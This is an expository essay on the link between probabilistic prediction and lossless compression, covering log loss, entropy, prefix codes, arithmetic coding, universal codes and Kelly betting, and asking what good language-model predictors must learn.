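# Prediction, compression and what a good predictor must learn

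## The argument from prediction to learned structure

Prediction and compression are closely related in information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures how many bits it takes to record or send a message. A forecaster who knows which outcomes are likely can give them short codewords and leave the long ones for rare events, so good forecasts allow short records. Claude Shannon founded the field on results of this kind in 1948. Many people have since gone further and concluded that a system that predicts or compresses its data well must have learned the regularities that produced the data. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, trace this idea through information theory, machine learning and AI research. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin put it most bluntly when he wrote that "comprehension is compression". The idea now attracts more attention because large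 language models are first trained to predict text.

Some steps of the argument are theorems and others are not. All of them depend on an exact notion of predicting well.

### Scoring a forecast

A probability forecast gives every possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers sum to 1. In a hypothetical town, it rains on a quarter of days, at random, with no day affecting the next. Three forecasters each announce a chance of rain for every day from Monday to Thursday. Ana says 25% every day, Ben says 50% and Clara says 5%. It rains only on Wednesday.

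Log loss, or surprisal, is −log p, where p is the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is 1 bit if the forecaster gave the outcome a probability of one half, 2 bits if one quarter, and 0 if the forecaster was certain of it.

| Forecaster | Chance of rain | Loss on each dry day | Loss on Wednesday | Average loss | Perplexity |
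|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 25% | 0.415 | 2 | 0.811 | 1.75 |
| Ben | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Clara | 5% | 0.074 | 4.322 | 1.136 | 2.20 |

Clara did very well on three days out of four and still finished behind Ben, who in effect tossed a coin. Log loss penalizes misplaced confidence heavily, and the penalty has no upper limit. A forecaster who gives rain a zero chance receives an infinite penalty on the first wet day. Roulston and Smith (2002), who argued for scoring weather forecasts this way in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, had to deal with this problem in practice. Forecast centres run a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions and count how many runs give each outcome, and sometimes no run gives the outcome that then happens. For temperature forecasts at Heathrow airport, Roulston and Smith added one fictitious run and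 split it equally between the possible outcomes. If all fifty real runs come out warmer than average, the forecast chance of a cold day is then about 1%, and the penalty if the day is cold is 6.7 bits.

The average log loss of a forecaster or model on some data is its cross-entropy. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy (2 to that power, if the unit is bits) and can be read as an effective number of choices. Ben's perplexity of 2 means that each day surprised him as much as a fair coin flip would.

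The entropy of a data source is the lowest average log loss that any forecaster can reach on it in the long run. For a source that produces outcome i with probability pᵢ, it equals −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. For the town this is ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0.415, or 0.811 bits a day. Ana's average equals the entropy because her 25% is the true chance and exactly one of these four days happened to be wet. Over any short stretch, luck can put a forecaster's average above or below the entropy.

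The remainder is relative entropy, or KL divergence, the extra average log loss from forecasting with the wrong distribution. If p is the true distribution and q the forecast, it equals Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is the expected cross-entropy minus the entropy. Ben's error adds 0.189 bits a day to his average loss, and Clara's adds 0.325 to hers. Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the forecast equals the true distribution. As Roulston and Smith point out, forecasters therefore expect their best score when they report what they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 25% expects a worse score from any other number.

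The older Brier score, which averages squared errors, also has this property, but it and log loss can rank two imperfect forecasters in opposite orders. Roulston and Smith compare forecasts of 5% and 47.5% for an event whose true chance is one in four. The 5% forecast does better on the Brier score, and the 47.5% forecast does better on log loss. The argument uses log loss because that is the score with an exact counterpart in compression.

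In real forecasting, nobody knows the true distribution, so nobody can calculate the entropy or the relative entropy. We can measure how many bits a day Ana beats Ben by, but we cannot tell from scores alone how far she still is from the best possible forecast.

### Language models as forecasters

A language model predicts text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, given the text so far. *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for", after which its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. If the next word is "all", the model's log loss is 1.18 bits.

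Pretraining, the first stage in building a large language model, repeats this step across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. At each position, the neural network outputs its probabilities and the training program computes the log loss on the token that came next. Gradient descent, an optimisation procedure, then adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss. The network makes its next prediction from the true token, whatever it had predicted. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each position is the token that follows. Developers later train the model further to follow instructions and suit people's preferences, but the only objective in pretraining is to lower average log loss. They often report this loss as perplexity, which is hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently.

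The argument that a system can learn much from an objective as narrow as predicting the next word generalises from simple cases. Jurafsky and Martin give examples of sentences with the ending missing. A model that gives a high probability to the right continuation of "The square root of 4 is" has learned a little arithmetic, and one that can finish a sentence naming the author of *A Room of One's Own* has learned a fact about Virginia Woolf.

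### The four premises

1. Predicting data under log loss and compressing it are the same task.
2. Compressing data requires exploiting its regularities.
3. Exploiting those regularities as well as possible requires representing the process that generates the data.
4. Real systems, with limited computation and limited data, come close enough to this ideal for premise 3 to apply to them.

The conclusion is that good predictors represent the regularities that generate their data.

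Premise 1 rests on Shannon's coding theorems. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains that a lossless code built from a language model's probabilities needs an expected number of bits equal to the model's cross-entropy, apart from a negligible overhead. Pretraining therefore minimises the compressed size of text, even if nobody uses the model to compress a file. For the town, a year of weather takes 365 bits at one bit per day, but about 296 with a code built on Ana's forecasts. Any compressor also yields a predictor if one assigns probability 2 to the power −ℓ to each string that compresses to ℓ bits. Developers of the largest models describe their work in these terms. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, treats training a compressor and training a predictor as equivalent.

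For premise 2, suppose instead that rain falls in the town on exactly every fourth day. The proportion of wet days is the same as before, and Ana's constant forecast of 25% still has an average loss of 0.811 bits a day. A forecaster who has noticed the cycle has a loss of zero. The difference can only come from the regularity. Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026), in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*, divide every compression method into modelling, which finds regularities, and coding, which turns them into short strings of bits. Some compressors never compute a probability. For example, gzip replaces stretches of text that have occurred before with pointers. But such a program still encodes some continuations in fewer bits than others, and *Information-computation trade-offs in non-linear transforms* (2025) states that a good compressor must contain a good probability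 model of its data, explicitly or implicitly.

The same effect appears gradually in real text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, report three models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on another 1.5 million. A model that used only the frequency of each word had a perplexity of 962. Using the previous word as well reduced perplexity to 170, and using the previous two reduced it to 109. These perplexities correspond to 9.9, 7.4 and 6.8 bits per word.

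These regularities are shallow, though, and premise 2 allows that. Queloz and Beckmann compare two ways of shortening the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of the planets. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of observations to three laws of motion. A clever stenographer could also have shortened the catalogue by abbreviating its recurring terms, without learning anything about the heavens. Both methods exploit regularities. Premise 3 is supposed to distinguish them, on the grounds that shorthand can shorten the record only so far and the shortest possible record requires the laws.

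Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave this premise its best-known form in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that predicting the next token well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to ...". On his view, one can fully compress the statistics of text only by working out what in the world produces them. People's thoughts, feelings and ideas shape what they write, so a good enough predictor of their writing has to take these into account. Elsewhere, Sutskever gave the example of a detective story, which Queloz and Beckmann retell. To reliably predict the name that the detective reads out on the last page, a reader has to have followed the characters' lies and motives.

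The intuition has a mathematical basis. Relative entropy is zero only when the predicted distribution matches the true one, so a predictor whose loss reaches the entropy of its source must give the same probabilities as the process that generated the data, in every context that process can produce. In the town with the four-day cycle, it must give rain a probability of 1 on exactly the days when it rains. This result does not establish how much more than matching these probabilities "representing the process" means.

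Premise 4 is necessary because premise 3 concerns an ideal predictor. An actual language model has a limited number of weights, sees a limited amount of text, and can use only so much computation on each token. Nobody knows the entropy of English prose, so nobody knows how far a model is from the ideal. Even a predictor whose average loss is very near the minimum can completely miss a strict rule, if the rule seldom matters. Suppose the town floods on exactly every 1,024th day. A forecaster who doesn't know the schedule, and each morning gives a flood one chance in 1,024, has an average loss only about 0.011 bits a day higher than one who knows it. Data may also contain regularities that take more computation to find than any real predictor has. Whether premise 4 holds depends on which regularities one cares about and how much computation it takes to find them.

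### Three senses of "represent"

The word "represent" in premise 3 and in the conclusion can mean at least three things, and the argument changes with the meaning.

In the weakest sense, a system represents a regularity if its outputs reflect it. For example, Jurafsky and Martin's word-pair model is built from counts of which word follows which in 9,332 sentences that people put to a restaurant guide in Berkeley. The word after "want" was "to" 66% of the time, the word after "to" was usually a verb, and the word after "eat" was usually a noun or an adjective. The model's predictions therefore reflect some English syntax, even though the model is a table of counts with no entry for "verb".

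In a stronger sense, a system represents a regularity if its internal state, meaning whatever it carries forward from one moment to the next, contains information about that regularity. *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* (2026), a paper on networks that learn by predicting an encoding of their data, includes a small example that one can work out exactly. The data are a string of zeros and ones in which each item depends on the two before it. A predictor with four internal states, one for each combination of the last two items, forecasts as well as possible. With two states, it can keep only the latest item and loses information it needs. With eight, it can keep the last three items, but it forecasts exactly as well as with four. Good prediction here requires the state to carry the last two items, but the state may or may not also carry a third, which doesn't affect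 the forecast.

In the most demanding sense, the system's internal workings use the regularity as a reusable part that does the same job in many different cases. Kepler's three laws are such a part, because they cover Mars, Jupiter and even Uranus, which Brahe never recorded. The stenographer's book merely carries information. It holds everything in Brahe's catalogue, so Kepler could have worked from it, but it contains no law that could be applied to a new planet. Queloz and Beckmann make a related distinction between competence, which shows in what an agent succeeds in doing, and understanding, which is a matter of how the agent's mind is organised.

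The argument is strong for outputs, because a predictor whose average log loss equals the entropy of its source must give the same probabilities as the generating process, by the property of relative entropy above. It still has force for internal states, since a system with only its state to work from cannot give different forecasts after two different pasts unless its state differs between them. People disagree about whether the argument extends to reusable parts. Log loss depends only on outputs, so two systems with the same outputs get the same score however differently they work inside. An argument that good predictors contain something like Kepler's laws therefore needs a premise beyond the score. One candidate is a limit on size, because a system too small to store every case separately can predict them all only by storing something that covers many cases at once.

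## Why a probability forecast is also a code

Premise 1 is that forecasting under log loss and compressing data are the same task. The proof requires a limit on how short codewords can be and a way to turn forecasts into codes that waste almost no bits. We assume for now that the sender and the receiver already have the same forecaster, so it does not have to be sent.

In the town where it rains on a quarter of days, half of the days are sunny and a quarter are cloudy. The rainy days split evenly between showers and storms. An observer sends each day's weather down a wire as zeros and ones.

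### Prefix codes

| Weather | Probability | −log₂ p | Fixed-length codeword | Variable-length codeword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 1/2 | 1 | 00 | 0 |
| Cloudy | 1/4 | 2 | 01 | 10 |
| Showers | 1/8 | 3 | 10 | 110 |
| Storms | 1/8 | 3 | 11 | 111 |

The code in the last column is the opening example in the notes for Stanford's data compression course, *EE274*. Its codewords differ in length and have no markers between them, but the receiver can always tell where each one ends. Suppose 0101100 arrives. Only one codeword begins with 0, so the first day was sunny. The next bit is 1, which could begin any of three codewords, so the receiver reads another bit and gets 10, which means cloudy. The remaining bits are 110, for showers, and 0, for sunny.

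This works because the code is a prefix code, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another. Other codes can be ambiguous. With the codewords 0, 1, 10 and 01, for example, the string 1001 has four different readings (Joudeh, 2021, *Data Compression*).

### The Kraft inequality

Short codewords are scarce. Once "sunny" has taken 0, every other codeword must begin with 1, and half of all possible strings are gone. Leon Kraft made this exact in 1949. If a prefix code has codewords of lengths l₁, l₂ and so on, then

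Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1.

MacKay (2002), in *Symbol Codes*, treats a codeword of length l as using 2^(−l) of a fixed total of 1. The variable-length code for the town uses 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8, which is the whole total.

The proof of the inequality uses a binary tree. The root branches to the strings 0 and 1, each of those branches to two strings of length two, and so on down to the length L of the longest codeword. The bottom row has 2^L nodes. A codeword of length l has 2^(L−l) of these beneath it, or is itself one of them if l = L. In a prefix code no codeword lies beneath another, so no two codewords share a node in the bottom row. The sum of 2^(L−l) over all codewords is therefore at most 2^L, and dividing by 2^L gives the inequality.

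Conversely, any whole-number lengths that satisfy the inequality are the lengths of some prefix code. We can build the code by taking the lengths from shortest to longest and, for each one, choosing a node at that depth that does not lie beneath an earlier codeword. The earlier codewords block a fraction of the nodes at that depth equal to the sum of their terms in the inequality. That sum is below 1 as long as another codeword is still to come, so a free node always remains.

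Some codes are decodable without being prefix codes. With the codewords 0, 01, 011 and 111, for instance, the receiver has to look ahead but can always work out the message. Brockway McMillan proved in 1956 that all such codes satisfy the same limit as prefix codes, which is that S, the sum of 2^(−l) over codewords of length l, is at most 1. Expanding S^N gives one term for every message of N symbols, and a message that takes m bits contributes 2^(−m). There are only 2^m strings of m bits and no two messages share one, so all the messages that take m bits contribute at most 1 in total. No message is longer than N times the length of the longest codeword, so S^N is at most N times that length. If S were above 1, S^N would grow exponentially with N and eventually exceed this bound, which grows only linearly.

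The budget rules out a code that shortens every file. Among all files of n bits, each one that a code shortens by at least ten bits uses at least 2^(−(n−10)) of the budget, so at most one file in 1,024 can shrink that much. Choosing a code therefore means guessing which files are likely to turn up.

### Lengths as probabilities, probabilities as lengths

The terms 2^(−l) in the Kraft inequality are positive and sum to at most 1, like probabilities, so we can read each term as the probability that a code implicitly gives to an outcome. The variable-length code implies the true chances of the town's weather. The fixed-length code implies a chance of one quarter for each kind of weather, which is the forecast of somebody who knows nothing about the town. If a code's terms sum to a number z below 1, dividing each term by z gives proper probabilities.

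A forecaster who gives an outcome probability q should give it a codeword of −log₂ q bits, which is the log loss if that outcome occurs. This is seldom a whole number, so the forecaster rounds it up. By Kraft's inequality, a prefix code with given codeword lengths exists if the sum of 2^(−length) over all codewords is at most 1. Rounding up makes each term at most q, and the probabilities sum to 1, so the code exists. *EE274* works through the probabilities 0.55, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.1. Rounding gives lengths of 1, 2, 4 and 4, and the codewords can be 0, 10, 1100 and 1101. The sum for these lengths is 7/8, and the remaining eighth corresponds to the unused string 111.

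### The source coding theorem

Suppose a source produces outcome i with probability pᵢ, and some code gives that outcome lᵢ bits. With implied probabilities qᵢ = 2^(−lᵢ)/z, each length is −log₂ qᵢ + log₂(1/z). Averaging over the source gives

average length = H(p) + D(p‖q) + log₂(1/z),

where H(p) is the entropy and D(p‖q) is the relative entropy.

Neither of the last two terms can be negative. By the Kraft inequality, z is at most 1, so log₂(1/z) is at least zero. The relative entropy is at least zero because ln x never exceeds x − 1. Hence Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) is at most Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ), which is at most zero, and the relative entropy is the negative of the first sum, converted from nats to bits. So no lossless code can have an average length below the entropy. The average length equals the entropy only if z is 1 and the code's implied probabilities are the true ones.

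Rounding up makes each codeword less than one bit longer than −log₂ pᵢ, so the average length is less than H(p) + 1, and the best code must also average less than that. Together with the lower bound of H(p), this is Shannon's source coding theorem for codes that give each outcome its own codeword. David Huffman's method always finds such a code with the shortest possible average length, which rounding up sometimes fails to do. It builds the tree from the bottom by repeatedly joining the two least likely outcomes. For five outcomes with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15, rounding up averages 2.5 bits and Huffman's code averages 2.30, while the entropy is 2.29.

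The middle term of the equation is the average number of extra bits caused by a wrong forecast. If a code meets the Kraft inequality with equality, its average length exceeds the entropy by exactly the relative entropy between the true distribution and the forecast the code implies. Joudeh shows that rounding up the lengths from a wrong forecast q gives an average between H(p) + D(p‖q) and one bit above that.

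In the town every probability is a power of one half, so no codeword length has to be rounded. The entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3, or 1.75 bits a day, and the variable-length code attains it. The fixed-length code, with its uniform forecast, uses 2 bits a day. The relative entropy is ½ log₂ 2 + ¼ log₂ 1 + ¼ log₂ ½, or 0.25 bits, which is the difference between the two codes. Over a year the observer sends about 639 bits with the variable-length code and 730 with the fixed-length code. If the four kinds of weather were equally common, the variable-length code would be based on the wrong forecast and would average 2.25 bits a day, so the fixed-length code would be better.

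MacKay points out that a perfect compressor outputs random bits. In the town's variable-length code, exactly half of the transmitted digits are ones in the long run, and no digit helps to predict the next. If one digit were more common, a second code could shorten the message further, which would take its average length below the entropy. Any regularity that a forecaster misses remains in the compressed message as bits that a better forecaster could have saved.

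### Arithmetic coding

A codeword has to be a whole number of bits long, which is very wasteful when the forecaster is nearly sure of the outcome. If the observer reports only whether it rained, each day's report takes at least one bit, so the message is no shorter with Ana's forecasts than with Ben's coin toss. In MacKay's example, a good forecaster who has seen "strings of ch" might give each of the next nine characters ("aracters" and a space) a probability of 0.99. The total log loss for those characters is 0.13 bits, but a code with one codeword per character needs nine.

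One remedy is to assign codewords to blocks of outcomes. The source coding theorem then applies to the block, so in a block of n independent outcomes, each outcome accounts for only 1/n of the extra bit. Stanford's *Arithmetic coding* describes a source with two letters, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 and an entropy of 0.47 bits per letter. Huffman's code uses 1 bit per letter when letters are encoded singly, 0.65 in pairs and 0.48 in blocks of five. But the number of codewords grows exponentially with block size, and blocks of five bytes already require about a trillion.

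Arithmetic coding, developed by Peter Elias, Jorma Rissanen and Richard Pasco, treats the entire message as one block and computes only that message's codeword. Suppose the forecaster gives the letters A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 at every step, and the message is BAC, the first three letters of the Stanford example. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the forecast. It keeps the first letter's part, divides that in the same proportions, and repeats the process for each remaining letter.

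| Letter to encode | Part for A | Part for B | Part for C | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| A | 0.3 to 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.45 |
| C | 0.3 to 0.345 | 0.345 to 0.42 | 0.42 to 0.45 | 0.42 to 0.45 |

The last interval is 0.03 wide, which is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2, the probability of the message. The intervals of different three-letter messages don't overlap, so any number inside this one identifies BAC. The encoder sends the bits 0110111, which represent the binary fraction 0.0110111, or about 0.4297. Whatever bits follow, the number stays below 0.4375 and so inside the interval.

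The decoder has the same forecasts and can draw the same divisions. The number 0.4297 lies between 0.3 and 0.8, so the first letter is B. Within that interval, it lies in the part for A, from 0.3 to 0.45, so the second letter is A. Within the part for A, it lies in the part for C, from 0.42 to 0.45, so the third letter is C. The decoder also needs a way to determine where the message ends. The encoder can send the length of the message first, or the alphabet can include an end mark, which then needs a small probability at every step.

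There is a simple rule for how many bits are enough. If the final interval has width P, take its midpoint and cut the binary expansion after k digits, where k is log₂(1/P) rounded up, plus one. The last digit is then worth at most P/2. Cutting lowers the number by less than P/2, so it stays above the bottom of the interval. Later bits raise it by at most P/2, so it doesn't pass the top. The message therefore takes fewer than log₂(1/P) + 2 bits. Since P is the product of the probabilities that the forecaster gave to the actual letters, log₂(1/P) is the sum of the log losses. So for any message at all,

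code length < total log loss + 2 bits.

This bound doesn't depend on averages or on any assumption about the source. For BAC the total log loss is 5.06 bits and the rule gives 7. That overhead is large for three letters, but it is still at most two bits for a whole book. Real computers work with limited precision, but Delétang and colleagues describe the added length as negligible with 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. If it rained in the town on exactly every fourth day, a forecaster who knew the cycle would never narrow the interval, and the rule would give one bit for the whole year. If a forecaster gives zero probability to something that then happens, the log loss is infinite and the interval has no width, so no finite string of bits can encode the message.

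The forecast may also change at every step. MacKay encodes the tosses of a bent coin with a model that updates its probabilities after each toss. The probability of b starts at 0.425, then rises to 0.57 after one b and 0.64 after two. The message bbba with its end mark takes nine bits to encode, and its total log loss is 8.0 bits. The encoder can start sending bits before the message ends. After the second b, the interval lies entirely in the upper half, so the first bit must be 1 and can be sent immediately. A language model also supplies new probabilities at each token, so it can use the same coder unchanged.

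### Turning a compressor into a forecaster

The Kraft inequality also applies to whole texts. Suppose a lossless compressor marks the end of its own output and uses l(x) bits on a text x of some fixed length. The probabilities 2^(−l(x))/z, where z is the sum of 2^(−l(x)) over all texts of that length, define a forecaster. Since z is at most 1 by the Kraft inequality, the forecaster's total log loss on x is at most l(x) bits. Computing its probability for the next letter requires adding up the probabilities of all the texts that continue that way, which may be slow even if the compressor is fast.

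A method that needs less computation looks only one symbol ahead. It compresses the text so far, then compresses it again with each candidate symbol added. Each candidate gets a probability proportional to 2 to the power of −n, where n is the number of bits it adds to the compressed length. If an "e" adds 2 bits and a "z" adds 7, "e" is 32 times as likely. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 cancels the effect of any constant part of the file, such as a header. Unlike the full sum, this method has no guarantee.

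Gzip can be turned into a forecaster, though a poor one for English prose. In 2023, Delétang and colleagues used it this way to generate text. They gave gzip 1,948 bytes of a Wikipedia article about the House of Lords, which broke off in the middle of a sentence about peers who hold two titles, and drew the next 100 bytes one at a time from the resulting probabilities. The output was close to gibberish, with scraps such as "of Lo" that gzip could have copied from earlier in the article. Chinchilla 70B, a language model from Google DeepMind, received the same opening and continued it with grammatical sentences about which title a peer may use. The comparison favors Chinchilla, which had seen Wikipedia in training. Also, a gzip file is always a whole number of bytes long, so many candidates for the next letter get exactly the same probability, which may explain some of the gibberish.

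The same subtraction can sort files into categories. In one method that Hurwitz and colleagues survey, the classifier compresses each category's examples with and without the new file, then picks the category in which the file adds the fewest bits. In their own tests, compression-based methods kept up with conventional ones and were decisively better at classifying malware.

### Any forecaster will do

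The equivalence holds only for log loss, since the Brier score can favour a forecast that gives a longer code. It also holds only for lossless codes. JPEG, for example, saves space partly by discarding detail, so the size of a JPEG file doesn't measure how well anything predicts the original image.

The forecaster can be anything, provided that the encoder and decoder can both reproduce its probabilities exactly. MacKay introduces arithmetic coding with a guessing game in which an English speaker guesses a text one character at a time. For "There is no reverse on a motorcycle", the speaker got 24 of 36 characters, counting spaces, on the first guess, though the "v" took 17 guesses. The guess counts are mostly ones, so they compress well, and an identical twin who makes the same guesses can recover the sentence from them.

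MacKay then replaces the twins with a table that lists, for every possible string of some fixed length, the speaker's guesses for the next character, in order. The sender and receiver each get a copy. For strings of ten characters, the table would need about 200 trillion entries, so nobody could compile it, but it would produce exactly the same compressed text as twins who saw only the last ten characters. Premise 1 therefore applies equally to a forecaster who knows English and to a list of that forecaster's answers.

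## Coding an unknown source, and the link to gambling

The codes described so far need a forecaster that sender and receiver already share, but often nobody has described the source in advance. An observer who has just moved to a town has no record of its rain, and a general-purpose compressor has to handle novels, photographs and bank records. Premise 1 still holds in these cases, but the code needs extra bits, and we can calculate how many.

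### Mixing forecasters

Suppose the observer can consult Ana, Ben and Clara but doesn't know which to trust. The observer gives each a starting weight of one third and announces the weighted average of the chances of rain they forecast. After each day, the observer multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave to the actual weather, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. In the week from the first example, Clara's weight rises to 53% after two dry days and drops to 15% after the wet Wednesday.

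If forecaster k has starting weight wₖ and gives a whole sequence x the probability pₖ(x), this procedure gives the sequence the probability m(x) = Σ wₖ pₖ(x). No term in the sum is negative, so m(x) is at least wₖ pₖ(x) for every k. Taking −log₂ of both sides gives

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of forecaster k + log₂(1/wₖ).

The mixture therefore loses at most log₂(1/w) bits more than the best forecaster in the class, where w is that forecaster's starting weight. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) derives the same bound. The bound applies to the total extra loss over a sequence of any length, and it assumes nothing about the source. With three equally weighted forecasters, it is 1.58 bits. Over the four days, Ana's total loss was 3.25 bits and the mixture's was 3.83. With a million equally weighted forecasters, the mixture would lose at most 20 bits more than the best one,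 or about 0.05 bits a day over a year.

The class can be infinite as long as the weights sum to 1, and Ray Solomonoff's predictor mixes over all computer programs. But a mixture's predictions are limited by the predictors in its class. If it rains exactly every fourth day, a mixture of Ana, Ben and Clara will settle on Ana's 25% instead of predicting which days will be rainy.

### When the chance itself is unknown

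A more natural class contains every constant chance of rain from 0 to 1. No single value then has a positive weight, so the bound above doesn't apply directly, but the mixture reduces to a simple counting rule. Weighting all the values equally gives Laplace's rule, which forecasts rain with probability (wet days so far + 1)/(days so far + 2). The Krichevsky-Trofimov (KT) rule uses (wet days so far + ½)/(days so far + 1). *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) explains that the KT rule is also a mixture, with more weight on chances near 0 and 1.

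| Day | Weather | Laplace's chance of rain | Loss | KT chance of rain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Dry | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Tuesday | Dry | 1/3 | 0.585 | 1/4 | 0.415 |
| Wednesday | Rain | 1/4 | 2 | 1/6 | 2.585 |
| Thursday | Dry | 2/5 | 0.737 | 3/8 | 0.678 |
| Total | | | 4.322 | | 4.678 |

The best constant forecast in hindsight is 25%, which loses 3.245 bits, so not knowing the chance added 1.08 bits to the loss of Laplace's rule and 1.43 to that of the KT rule. Laplace's rule does better on this string, but its worst-case loss is larger. In a year without rain, the best constant forecast loses nothing, Laplace's rule loses 8.5 bits and the KT rule 5.1. *Universal Coding on Infinite Alphabets* (2008) gives a bound for the KT rule that holds for every string. With two possible outcomes, it loses at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits more than the best constant forecast over n days.

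The ½ log₂ n is roughly the number of bits needed to state the chance of rain as precisely as n days of data allow. The frequency of rain over n days gives the true chance only to within roughly 1/√n, so the data can distinguish about √n different values, and it takes ½ log₂ n bits to name one of them. Jorma Rissanen, one of the developers of arithmetic coding, showed in 1984 that having k unknown parameters adds about (k/2) log₂ n bits to the code length of someone who knows them. This excess is the redundancy of the code. For the chance of rain it is about 4.3 bits in the first year, or 0.012 bits a day, and the daily figure falls towards zero as the record grows. A code is universal for a class of sources if its redundancy per symbol tends to zero for every source in the class.

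Better forecasting methods can reduce this loss only slightly. *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures* (2024) gives a formula for the smallest worst-case loss that any method can guarantee relative to the best constant forecast. For a year of rain, this is 4.6 bits, half a bit less than the KT rule's loss. *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality* (2026) describes a related limit. For almost every value of the parameters, no single rival code can beat the mixture by an unbounded number of bits.

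Language models face the same problem when a prompt contains data from a new source. *Universal Prediction in the Age of Large Language Models* (Bondaschi, 2026) studies one setting where a randomly chosen process generates each training sequence, and each item depends only on a few before it. A model can learn in training what kind of process to expect, but it has to estimate the probabilities for each new sequence from the sequence itself. The best predictor for such data is known from theory, so Bondaschi can compare how transformers and another type of network implement it.

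### Betting with a forecast

Log loss also measures money. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before the bookmakers hear them. The wire is noisy, so the gambler knows only that each report is probably right. The teams are evenly matched and the bookmakers pay even money. Kelly asked how much the gambler should bet.

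Take a race between two horses at even odds, so that a winning dollar returns two. The true chance that the favourite wins is 0.75, and only the gambler has a forecast better than a coin toss. Each race, the gambler divides all of the available capital between the horses. If the winner's share was b, the capital is multiplied by 2b, and its base-2 logarithm grows by 1 + log₂ b. A gambler who divides the money in proportion to a forecast therefore has

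growth per race = 1 − average log loss.

With m horses, each paying m dollars for one, the constant is log₂ m instead of 1.

| Share bet on the favourite | Growth in bits per race | $1 after 100 races, 75 of them won by the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | $1 |
| 0.6 | 0.117 | $3,300 |
| 0.75 | 0.189 | $480,000 |
| 0.95 | −0.136 | less than a hundredth of a cent |
| 1 | no capital left after the first loss | $0 |

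Betting according to the true forecast earns 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits per race. A forecast of 0.6 has an average log loss of 0.883, so betting according to it earns 0.117. The gap of 0.072 equals the relative entropy, 0.75 log₂(0.75/0.6) + 0.25 log₂(0.25/0.4). A gambler with Clara's overconfidence who bets 95% on the favourite eventually goes broke, despite being right about which horse is better.

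The odds also imply a forecast, here one half for each horse. Tune (2013), in *Information Theory*, gives the general formula for odds with no bookmaker's cut. The growth rate is the relative entropy from the true chances to the bookmaker's implied forecast, minus the relative entropy from the true chances to the gambler's forecast. A gambler therefore makes money in the long run only if their forecast is closer to the true chances than the bookmaker's.

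Betting everything on the favourite maximises the expected capital, which would be 1.5¹⁰⁰ dollars after 100 races. All of that expectation comes from the chance, about one in three trillion, that the favourite wins every time. Kelly argued that a gambler who bets in proportion to the true chances will, with probability one, eventually overtake anyone who always uses a different split, and stay ahead. The argument uses logarithms because reinvested returns multiply, so their logarithms add. It doesn't assume that people value money logarithmically. In Kelly's counterexample, the gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. His best policy is then to put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return, and log loss no longer measures the value of a forecast.

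In gambling, a mixture corresponds to dividing money among several bettors. If a fund divides its money equally between Ana, Ben and Clara, it ends with at least a third of what it would have had by giving everything to the best of them, however badly the other two do. In base-2 logarithms, that factor of three is the same 1.58 bits as before.

### Measuring the entropy of English

Shannon and later researchers had people predict the output of a source whose probabilities are unknown in order to estimate its entropy. MacKay's guessing game comes from Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). Shannon took 100 samples of fifteen characters from Dumas Malone's biography *Jefferson the Virginian* and had a subject guess each character until the guess was right. The alphabet was the 26 letters and the space, and the subject could consult a dictionary and tables of letter frequencies.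 In a further test, the subject knew the preceding 100 characters and guessed the next one correctly on the first try in 80 of 100 cases.

As with MacKay's twins, a code for the guess counts is also a code for the text. The entropy of the counts' overall frequencies is therefore an upper bound on the entropy of the next character. Shannon also proved a lower bound, Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i, where qᵢ is the share of characters that take i guesses. The lower bound holds for an ideal guesser, and Shannon argued from rough calculations that it would still hold when people make mistakes. With 100 characters of context, the lower bound was 0.6 bits per character and the upper bound was 1.3.

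*Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment Using Mechanical Turk* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019) reports that Shannon's only subject was his wife and that each of his bounds rested on only 100 observations. Ren and colleagues repeated the game online with 683 people, who made 172,954 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The lowest upper bound they measured directly was 1.41 bits, with 69 characters of context. Extrapolating to unlimited context gave 1.22 bits. They also found that an estimate may need as many as a thousand predictions at each context length, and that smaller samples may underestimate the entropy.

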